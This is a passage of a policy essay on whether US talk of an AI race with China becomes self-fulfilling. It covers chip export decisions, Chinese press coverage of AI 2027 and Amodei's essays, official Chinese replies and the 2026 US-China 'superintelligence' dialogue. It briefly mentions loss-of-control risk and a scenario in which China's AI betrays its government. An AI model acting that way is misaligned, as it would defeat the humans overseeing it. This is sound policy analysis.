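The result suggests that a short nationalist argument does not easily turn ordinary Americans against cooperation. But the control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the race claim itself. It also took place four years before ChatGPT was released and did not suggest to participants that the loser's political system might fall. Most importantly, Hanania's argument concerns officials, who may respond to different things than the public does.

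Recent polls show that the public has not embraced the idea of a race. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a spring 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The poll had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that opposition would have been even higher without the talk of China.

### Selling chips to the rival

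The chips that Washington lets Nvidia sell to China are the best evidence that it is not racing for decisive advantage. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the export controls. The requirement cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock. By the summer the administration had decided to allow the sales again. Phenomenal World (2025) connects this decision to a new priority of exporting American chips, data storage and AI models as a package. The administration later allowed Nvidia to ship the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to China under certain conditions.

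Aschenbrenner would regard selling American chips to China as close to madness, because it gives China the means to catch up. The sales make sense if winning the race means gaining market share. David Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. Rendall and colleagues add that AI development still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

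The sales weaken the idea that the essays captured American policy. If China were copying Washington's priorities in 2025, as Hanania expects, it would mostly have seen a government trying to build data centres, remove regulations and win customers. But the sales do not prove that nobody in Washington believes in a race for decisive advantage. Governments contain factions, and Nvidia had good access to this administration. The Biden administration, which was more worried about AGI, had kept tightening the controls.

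### The calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of an American lead, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. But Amodei kept his position on China. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he also asked for stronger controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

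His proposal applies the 2024 essays' idea of using a lead for safety work, and it runs the same risk that China will see the controls as hostile and speed up.

In response, American politicians argued from the same premise. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought that the laboratories should be accountable for what they make, but that staying ahead of China was important. Trump also refused to slow AI development.

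Here the race claim worked against some of the people who had done most to spread it. Amodei had argued for years that democracies must stay ahead, so when he asked for a slower pace, politicians could reply that China would overtake the democracies. Johnson might have opposed a moratorium anyway, since many in his party dislike regulating business. But he could answer the laboratory heads with a claim they could not easily dismiss, because they had made it themselves.

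The United States stayed in contact with China. Xi visited Trump in Washington late that month, and the two governments have a dialogue on AI. Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the White House calls the subject of that dialogue "superintelligence". The word marks a change from 2025, when Krishnan was dismissing imminent AGI as a distraction, but people can use it without believing that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the others. A month after the visit, Common Dreams complained that it had produced little of substance on AI and that the two sides had mostly discussed trade and resources. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI again in Shenzhen in the week of 16 November, at the annual summit of Pacific economies.

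## How Chinese media covered the essays

The original English essays are apparently accessible in mainland China, but many Chinese readers will have learned of them from summaries in the technology press. These summaries usually kept the forecasts about AI and often left out the discussion of rivalry with China.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland sources that discussed four of the essays. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who reads Chinese, did the research on sabbatical as a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He recorded, among other things, whether each source took a position on the essay and whether it mentioned competition between the United States and China. His article doesn't list the sources, the search terms or the rules he used to classify sources, so other researchers can't easily check the percentages.

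| Essay | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | State-affiliated coverage | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | 13 | hundreds of thousands | none found | not given |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) | 6 | hundreds of thousands | a state-backed think tank | not given |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | over 20 | probably over 1 million | The Paper, a state news site | 60% |
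| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | over 20 | probably over 1 million | The Paper | 18% |
| All four | 61 | | | 43% |

*Situational Awareness*, which argues hardest for an American race, got much less coverage than the two later essays. Some of the 13 articles about it came in a second wave about a year after publication, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, attracted attention. According to Fortune (2026), the fund grew to $45 billion on heavily leveraged bets on memory-chip and data-centre companies, and was struggling to survive by the end of July 2026. Readers of the second-wave articles may have cared more about which shares he owned than about his government project.

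Duff suggests coverage grew because advanced AI was becoming a bigger topic in China, perhaps partly due to DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But *Superintelligence Strategy* came out after that success and got the fewest articles, so an essay's subject probably mattered as well as its date.

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on *The Adolescence of Technology* reached nearly 280,000 views and threads on *AI 2027* nearly 200,000. These audiences were small compared with the Chinese audience for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, but they could still include a good part of China's AI engineers and investors.

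### What the summaries left out

About 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essay they described. A neutral summary doesn't show that its author agrees with the essay or even takes it seriously, so these sources don't establish the serious and sympathetic pattern that Duff describes. Some of the writing was warm, though. AI Era (新智元), an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he wants to end chip sales to China and regards its ruling party as a grave threat. A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

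The sources were much gloomier than the official press usually is. Van Noort's 2024 analysis of Chinese state-aligned media, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found much national pride and optimism about AI and almost no discussion of risk.

Only 43 percent of Duff's sources, or about 26, mentioned US-China competition, nearly always in passing. If each source covered a single essay, roughly 12 of these were about *AI 2027* and 4 about *The Adolescence of Technology*. That leaves about ten of the 19 articles on *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. So nearly half of the articles about those two essays, which are largely about the rivalry, did not mention it.

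Some Chinese writers left out Amodei's references to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and others replaced them with vaguer terms. A summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* by 硅星GenAI mentioned the misuse of AI for "seizing power" without saying who Amodei thought might do this. A Chinese headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news provider, published an almost complete translation of the essay but cut the paragraph that singles out the Party. Its readers could still learn that a dictatorship might use AI to make itself permanent, but not that Amodei, the head of a leading American laboratory, was referring to their own government.

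These cuts remove what matters most to the regime stake, the knowledge that influential Americans hope AI will weaken the Party.

### The first week of *AI 2027*

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an earlier study posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, shows in more detail how this happened with one essay. It describes nine Chinese items, most of them from 4 to 7 April, just after AI 2027 appeared. The search covered news sites, forums, video platforms, microblogs and personal blogs, and used Deep Research, an AI search tool, to look for more. The study compares what each item kept and cut, and doesn't give percentages because they would mean little with nine items.

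AI Era, a commercial account, published the most important of the nine articles less than a day after *AI 2027* was released. Its summary included a timeline that omitted every event involving China, including the theft of the American model's weights and the centralisation of Chinese research. Sina Finance, a large financial site, republished the article, as did The Paper, the one state-affiliated outlet that Duff found covering *AI 2027*. Because The Paper's coverage was a republished commercial summary whose timeline left out China, it is very weak evidence that anyone in the government had taken an interest.

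Several of the nine items gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages, when it was 71. The LessWrong post concludes that the writers were copying from one another. If the copying continued, a handful of editors may have made some of the omissions Duff counted a year later, and the 61 sources may represent fewer than 61 separate decisions.

Less prominent writers were often more frank. On his personal blog, Liu Wei covered the espionage, China's failure to catch up and how China's own AI betrayed its government, though he called China 东大, literally "East Big". He may not have been living in China. Someone on Juejin, a site for programmers, retold the whole story, including the parts about Taiwan, and labeled it science fiction. The post had 24 views after two weeks. A blogger on Tencent News kept the line in which China "fully awakens" in mid-2026, then joked that it had woken up ahead of schedule.

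Some omissions may not be political. One person uploaded only the first 46 minutes of Dwarkesh Patel's three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. The LessWrong post treats the missing part, which includes a discussion of racing China, as a sign of editorial preference. But that part also covers whether superintelligence could transform science, which is hardly a sensitive topic in China, so the uploader may simply have stopped early.

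The Zhihu thread on *AI 2027* is the best evidence of what Chinese readers think when they do read about the rivalry. It had more than 155,000 views within days, and users seemed to have read the scenario in the original English. Many complained of prejudice against China, and one asked why former OpenAI people hated the country when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others called the scenario half science fiction, or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. A few wanted their government to take a harder line with the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan". The post describing the thread does not mention anyone who wanted China to build superintelligence first.

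### Who made the cuts

Neither study found an order from the authorities to remove mentions of the rivalry. Duff thinks there probably wasn't one, because the originals are accessible and some Chinese writers discuss the sensitive parts openly. The inconsistent coverage supports his view, since an order to all major outlets would probably have produced more uniform results. One translator changed a phrase, an editor elsewhere cut a paragraph, and other writers kept the references to China.

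The LessWrong post suggests that writers censored themselves, avoiding anything that might lead a platform to delete their accounts. This is the best explanation for the altered wording, since a translator who writes "large state entities" has understood the original. It also means that the state influenced the coverage without having to read it.

Duff adds that Chinese technology readers may be more interested in new technology than in geopolitics. This could explain why short summaries leave out geopolitics and why so few outlets covered *Superintelligence Strategy*. It can't explain why Wall Street News printed nearly all of a very long essay but cut one paragraph, since keeping it would have added little length. Complaints on Zhihu also suggest that plenty of readers care how Americans portray their country.

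Software may also have removed some articles. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) cites a TechCrunch report about a leaked Chinese database that revealed a system using language models to flag politically sensitive material. If platforms deleted articles about the rivalry before Duff collected his sample, the 43 percent figure makes Chinese authors look more cautious than they were.

The gap between 60 and 18 percent is also hard to interpret because it has two possible explanations. Self-censorship would affect coverage of *The Adolescence of Technology* more, since criticising the Party by name is riskier than mentioning competition. But China is also central to *AI 2027*, while Amodei discusses it in one part of an essay that covers many other risks, so an honest summary of a few hundred words might well leave it out. Separating the two explanations would require counting how often writers in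 countries with a freer press left China out of their summaries of the same essays.

The nearest thing to such a comparison is *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), which used language models to extract the implied lesson from 12,924 news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were more often cautionary, and stories of innovation and collaboration were more common elsewhere. Most of the difference came from the generally negative tone of North American news, not from any special worry about AI. Chinese editors may therefore play down conflict partly out of habit. However, the study covered only articles written in English and did not measure how often they mentioned the rivalry.

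The LessWrong post proposes using censorship as a clue to what the leadership thinks. It predicts that if Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national security, the government would block foreign forecasts more consistently, allow less variety in what Chinese writers say about AI, and start promoting an official message. One reader objected that the national firewall works from a list of banned sites and can take months to add even a popular new one. Another thought the censors might tolerate predictions of conflict but ban advocacy of it.

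Duff's study weakens the first objection, because the essays still appeared to be accessible in May 2026, more than a year after *AI 2027* was published and nearly two years after *Situational Awareness*. He also saw no coordinated state messaging about transformative AI. This suggests that AGI had not become a security priority, assuming a worried government would censor the subject. But such a government might want its engineers to keep reading about it.

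### From a foreign essay to Chinese policy

Duff thinks that writers at outlets like AI Era may influence policymakers and staff at Chinese AI companies. He relies on Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, whose *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, events such as the sudden popularity of ChatGPT create a problem. Xi Jinping's views and Party ideology then determine how officials understand it. Academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about solutions, often borrowing from abroad. Finally, the ministries and Party bodies write the rules. A proposal may move back and forth between these layers several times.

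Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows an idea about algorithms through most of its path from American academia to Chinese regulation. Chinese sociologists who studied food-delivery workers drew on the American research. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* used the sociologists' work in a long article about how the apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights. The American research had helped shape the argument, but the deaths of Chinese riders made it persuasive, and the article caused a public outcry. Less than a year later, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that protected workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. People who had advised on the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this protection.

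Companies can also introduce ideas. In May 2020, while Chinese officials were preparing to regulate "deepfakes", Tencent's research institute published a report that discussed American and European proposals. It recommended the milder term "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in Chinese state media. The regulator used the term in the title of its draft rules in January 2022.

Sheehan's third example shows how hard it is to prove foreign influence. During the regulator's consultations, one expert mentioned a public directory of the algorithms that New York City's agencies use, and China later created its own registry. But a Chinese legal scholar had proposed such a registry in 2016.

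All three examples concern rules for online services, and Sheehan deliberately left out policies that promote the AI industry. He finds that debate about regulation is lively partly because the questions are technical and new. Chinese writers have very little room to argue about highly sensitive subjects such as Taiwan. A decision to race the United States for superintelligence would surely be closer in sensitivity to Taiwan than to delivery apps. Sheehan's research therefore gives little reason to expect journalists and academics to have the same influence on such a decision.

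The warning that people might lose control of AI could pass through this funnel quite easily because it does not contradict the official line. Party leaders already want AI to be "controllable", although they originally meant political control. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) describes how the warning spread. Gao Wen, the director of a major laboratory who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 arguing that an AGI able to improve itself would be catastrophic without countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, signed a similar warning with Western colleagues in 2023. By July 2024 a major Party document included a call for oversight of AI safety, although the Party did not explain which dangers it meant.

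Senior scientists did most of this work through research papers and meetings with foreign colleagues, so they did not need to read AI Era to learn what Western researchers thought. The technology press is therefore less likely to be essential to the pathway, though it may help an idea spread among younger engineers.

The race claim would fare differently, with some parts spreading more easily than others. Few Chinese writers could publicly discuss the hope that the Party will lose. The essays would add little to the fear of falling behind, because Chinese policy advisers already like to quote a Party saying, "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". But the essays could add the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. An adviser could put that belief into patriotic language and pass it on without mentioning democracy.

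The adviser would first have to think superintelligence was near. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, although he had written about its dangers three years earlier. Someone with his views might recommend safety research and see no reason to race.

The safety warning makes an agreement look better than winning a race alone, because the winner might lose control of extremely powerful AI, though it could conceivably also encourage a race by suggesting that such AI may arrive soon. Some Chinese coverage emphasized cooperation. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI and human extinction with two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. A Chinese commentary that appeared on several sites stressed Sanders's proposal for a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War.

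### What officials may have read

Neither study can show what officials read in private. Some will know enough English to read the essays themselves, and a ministry can order a translation or ask a think tank for a report. China's state news agencies also write confidential reports for officials on subjects the public press avoids. A translator working for a security agency would have no reason to remove the passages about rivalry, since the agency would want to know about those most.

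One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that the limited public interest could mean either that China as a whole had failed to notice what was coming, or that its leaders had noticed and kept their discussions off the public internet. Duff's larger sample can't settle this either. He suggests that the technology press influences policymakers, but he does not identify a decision that any article affected.

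His findings weaken one version of the self-fulfilling account, in which members of the public, such as engineers and investors, read that Americans plan to use superintelligence to defeat China and urge their own government to respond. This is less likely to happen when most of the summaries never mention the contest with China. It could still happen, because a large minority did mention it and readers could easily open the originals. But on Zhihu, where users had evidently read about the contest, the reactions reported on LessWrong were mostly resentment and scepticism.

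Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that almost everyone promoting the story of a race for lasting dominance has links to the United States. The Chinese technology press mostly played the contest down, which is consistent with that conclusion. But the coverage would look much the same if Chinese writers who believed in such a race were afraid to say so.

The version of the argument in which officials read the essays themselves remains untested. Officials who read a full translation would see everything that Wall Street News and the headhunting firm cut.

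## How Chinese officials and policy advisers answer the race claim

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down and warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. By Monday, China's Foreign Ministry had accused him of fearmongering. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also responded. These responses show that some Chinese officials hear about American essays within days, but they don't show that the people who decide how much China spends on AI have read the essays or believe them.

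How much a Chinese statement reveals depends partly on how close the speaker is to policy decisions. Xi Jinping and other top leaders are closest, and they use speeches and Party documents to direct the rest of the government. Ministries come next, each speaking for the state within its own field. State think tanks write for officials, though outsiders rarely know which papers officials read. Professors who advise the government know some of its thinking but also have their own opinions. Private remarks reported by foreigners come last.

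The people furthest from power are often the freest to speak frankly, but they may know nothing about the decisions they discuss. An engineer at dinner may say exactly what he thinks, while a leader's speech to foreign guests is partly promotional. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, also advise caution with any source that claims "China does X", because the party-state consists of bodies and people with their own plans.

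### The leaders

Chinese leaders talked about competition in AI long before the American essays of 2024. On 31 October 2018, Xi told a Politburo study session that developing AI would help China win the initiative in global technological competition, which is a much smaller aim than permanently dominating everyone else. He accepted the rivalry as a fact and concluded that China must keep the key technologies in its own hands.

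Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, that disorderly competition between countries would turn AI into a "grey rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. He added that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Ding reportedly heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which would put him close to important decisions. But his audience of foreign investors and politicians would have liked to hear that China was the responsible party.

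Xi spoke to a different audience on 25 April 2025, when the Politburo held another study session on AI. This was ten months after *Situational Awareness* and five months after the congressional commission proposed an AGI Manhattan Project. If either had convinced Xi that one country would soon rule the rest, he could have told his colleagues then. According to the published summary, he told them to face up to the areas where China lagged, mobilise the whole nation's resources for advanced chips and basic software, and concentrate on practical applications. He used the rivalry to argue for self-reliance, which the American chip controls explain better than the essays do.

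However, outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a July 2026 collection of specialists' comments. If Xi had ordered a secret programme, the state news agency would be very unlikely to have announced it.

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, days after Trump had presented his AI Action Plan. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke contrasts Trump's statement that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it" with Li's proposal for a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Li also warned that the technology might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, judged his proposal vague on details and dates in its *Special Edition* newsletter.

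A year later the organisation existed, with headquarters in Shanghai. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes it as an attempt to compete with the United States over AI rules and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. If she is right, Li was entering the contest for users that David Sacks wanted America to win, despite publicly rejecting the race.

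In his keynote speech in July 2026, Xi talked about people working alongside intelligent machines, renewed China's commitment to open-source AI, and mentioned the risk of "loss of control" (失控). Arcesati calls this his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, but she is not sure he means what Western researchers mean by it. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's leading theory journal had used "human control" in a broad sense that included preserving people's judgement and power.

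Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggests that officials changed their tone because Chinese models were approaching the frontier. While those models lagged, officials thought the dangers of the most capable systems were far off. If she is right, China's own progress did more than American warnings to get the leaders' attention. That supports the defenders of the 2024 essays, who argued that the Party would notice without the essays' help. But once Xi had noticed, he talked about regulation and early warning systems. Lu adds that Chinese leaders have an incentive to share the concerns of foreign audiences as their companies look for customers abroad, and she can't yet say whether action will follow.

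Chinese leaders still worry about falling behind. Transformer quotes an article in *People's Daily* by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, that compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. No country can win a technology like electricity once and for all, so the comparison fits ordinary competition. But in the Party's account of modern history, China missed the industrial revolution and then suffered a century of humiliation by countries that had industrialized, so a Chinese planner who doesn't believe in a single winner can still regard being late as a disaster.

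### The ministries and the charge of containment

When asked on 14 September about Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An editorial in the state newspaper Global Times the day before was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that seemed concerned with safety everywhere but was full of provisions for containing China.

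That reading is understandable, because Amodei did ask Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. He also wrote that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation. In the spiral model, an American call for restraint might calm a frightened rival. But Amodei combined his call with a demand to keep China weaker, and the newspaper judged the call by that demand.

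Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the same day as the editorial. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. He also warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, as well as its critical infrastructure. Of these official statements, his comes closest to saying that the regime itself is at stake, since he says a foreign power's AI could endanger the political system.

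Chen could hardly have written this in reply to an essay published the day before. But Amodei had argued in January that democracies should have AI capable of weakening autocracies from within, and Chen describes that danger from the other side. Their agreement is not very surprising, because the Ministry of State Security exists to catch spies and subversives, and Chinese security officials were warning about foreign subversion through the internet long before anyone could do it with AI. Chen's fear is also about what hostile governments might do with AI at any stage, including now. He can hold it without believing that the first country to build superintelligence wins everything, and a government that shared his fear might spend its money on censorship and cyberdefence rather than on a race to build it.

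Wang Yi, the foreign minister and a member of the Politburo, took nearly the opposite line two months later. *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state radio, VOV, describes his meeting with American political party representatives in Beijing on 13 November. Wang called for more cooperation on technology and AI and opposed the habit of turning such subjects into questions of security and politics, a process that securitisation theory describes. His colleague Chen had just done this, which suggests that officials' language depends on their ministry and audience as much as on any settled view.

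Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, came closest to answering the claim that democracies must beat autocracies. According to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), she said on 16 November that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. She was responding to a journalist's question about an agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries, which Zeng (2026) describes in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* as an agreement on AI supply chains. Her answer would apply equally well to Amodei's "entente" of democracies.

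### What advisers make of the forecasts

Officials can treat American warnings as a pretext for containment without saying whether the forecasts behind them are true. Chinese scientists discuss that question more.

Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, gave the lecture at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. In Shanghai three months later, Concordia AI reports, he warned that people could lose control of an AI system that kept improving itself. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of a few months might become decisive relies on the same mechanism. So at least one scientist who has briefed the Chinese leadership already takes a central premise of the race narrative seriously, and he treats it as a reason for caution. Whether he gave the Politburo the same warning is not public.

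Zeng Yi, one of the two Chinese academics on Bernie Sanders's panel in 2026, had gone further in 2023, when he told the United Nations Security Council that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. At the Shanghai conference in 2025, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These speakers accept the American forecasts about danger, but in these remarks they didn't take the further step of concluding that China must build the dangerous technology first.

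Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that the American approach of building larger language models with more computing power will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao think that a true AGI must have a body to act in the physical world. An official who took Zhu's advice would see America's enormous data centres as an expensive gamble and would probably want more robots in response.

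Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Chinese AI researchers and companies focus less on when AGI will arrive or on self-improving machines, and more on building useful applications. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that Americans describe AGI as a heroic story in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and humanity enters a new era, and that he sees little of this in China. Both men know the field well, but they spend much of their time explaining China to foreigners and could underestimate ambitions that people state only in Chinese or only in private.

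International relations scholars, at least those whom the state press quotes, tend to discuss AI as another part of the trade relationship. On 19 November 2026, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried comments from Wu Xinbo of Fudan University and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization. Wu wanted officials on both sides to carry out their presidents' agreements. The US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips three days earlier, and He Weiwen thought Washington should deal with the negative factors it had introduced into the relationship. Neither comment treats those chips as the key to the Chinese state's survival, but a newspaper that wanted to welcome the summit would not have looked for a comment that did.

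American collections are also selective, but in the opposite direction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese warnings and safety initiatives. MIRI, a research institute in California, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and as the title shows, it was looking for encouragement. A search of Chinese writing for signs of ambition could produce an equally accurate but much more frightening report.

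Chinese military writers' interests are narrower than a race for superintelligence and don't depend on any opinion about AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese armed forces want AI mainly so that commanders can decide and act faster than an adversary.

### Conversations reported by foreigners

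The most direct support for the self-fulfilling account is anecdotal, which is the weakest kind of evidence. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks talking to people in China and published his impressions as *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*. He found plenty of technical competence but little sign that the government was willing to fund an attempt to build AGI. When he asked what might make it willing, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile US government project would do so fastest, especially if its stated aim was American dominance.

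Todd concluded that Americans who want to keep their lead should say as little as possible and hope that nothing changes. If they went ahead with a project anyway, they would need much stricter export controls. His reasoning applies the trust dilemma, since Chinese leaders would conclude from the project that America was not going to hold back.

It is a sensible guess, but it was one suggestion among many admissions of ignorance, and it was a prediction about how a government would behave. Nobody has been able to check it because Washington never began such a project. Todd's title highlights the suggestion, so a reader who remembers only the title may think his contacts agreed on it.

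Steve Hsu, an American physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, met venture capitalists and technologists in Beijing in 2024 and heard "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. They thought China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI or superintelligence, because the government had national plans for data centres and domestic chips. Hsu said he couldn't reveal much more.

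If Hsu's contacts were right, the Chinese state was already paying attention to AI when Todd's contacts were wondering what would make it do so. But not falling far behind is a modest aim for a country that supposedly believes the winner takes everything. The forum post *Gwern on creating your own AI race* reprints Hsu's remarks in a discussion of China as a "fast follower", a country that lets others do the expensive pioneering and then catches up. Hsu's remarks can therefore be cited as evidence either that China is racing or that it is content to wait.

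Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

This is a subtler effect than the one Todd's contact predicted. A race can start without any leader reading the plan and ordering one, if officials and scientists who want more caution lose arguments to opponents who ask why China should hold back while the Americans push ahead. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI makes the related complaint that the race frame crowds out better policy.

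Still, the advocates of guardrails don't seem to have done badly afterwards. A year later Xi was talking publicly about loss of control, and Schaefer expected tighter rules on what Chinese companies may release. The advocates might have won more, or sooner, without the American plan, but one unnamed participant's account isn't enough to establish that. Anyone who wants Washington to soften its language also has a reason to tell an American visitor that it does harm.

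Western readers get a selective account of what Chinese insiders think. The Chinese who meet a visiting American to talk about AI are more likely than most to speak English, have foreign colleagues and favour cooperation. Officials in sensitive posts are unlikely to attend, and those who do will be careful about what they say. The visitor, usually after a short stay, then reports what seems surprising or useful, often without naming sources. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, for example, spent two weeks there in 2026 and came home with proposals for diplomacy. Such testimony can show that an idea is circulating in China, but it is a poor guide to how many people hold it or whether any of them has influence.

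### A dialogue with two names

China and the United States held official talks on AI in 2024 and returned to the subject in September 2026, but within the week they were using different words for it. Their teams discussed AI during trade negotiations, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super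 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Chinese sources did not do the same. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) calls the talks 中美人工智能对话, "the China-US AI dialogue". ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, and put the Chinese word for superintelligence in quotation marks to mark it as someone else's term.

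The Trump administration seems to use "super intelligence," or "SI," loosely. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, explains "SI" as what people commonly call AI, so the president may be thinking of chatbots and drones when he uses the term. But a Chinese analyst who takes it literally will conclude that the United States is openly competing for supremacy in machines far beyond human ability. The term could make American plans look more alarming in Chinese than they are, just as the Chinese phrase for AGI can make Chinese plans look more alarming in English translation.

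China's choice of negotiator is also consistent with seeing AI mainly as an economic matter. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, names He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade with the United States, as the head of the Chinese side. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese delegation in 2024. Another of its spokespeople, Guo Jiakun, had said on 28 September that China was willing to talk, and he also insisted on a central role for the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Leaving AI to the trade negotiators also puts safety in the same talks as chip controls, so either side can delay progress on one to get concessions on the other.

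Bessent set out the American aims in New York on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to warn each other promptly of serious incidents and to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The new American chip restrictions followed six days later, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries opposed them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA notes, however, that no written statement from the talks contains it. In the Chinese account in Global Times,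 Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control, but the account includes no remarks from him about the military.

The two leaders may have agreed and Beijing may have preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a specific promise. Either way, the understanding does not resolve the hard questions. Liao thinks that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

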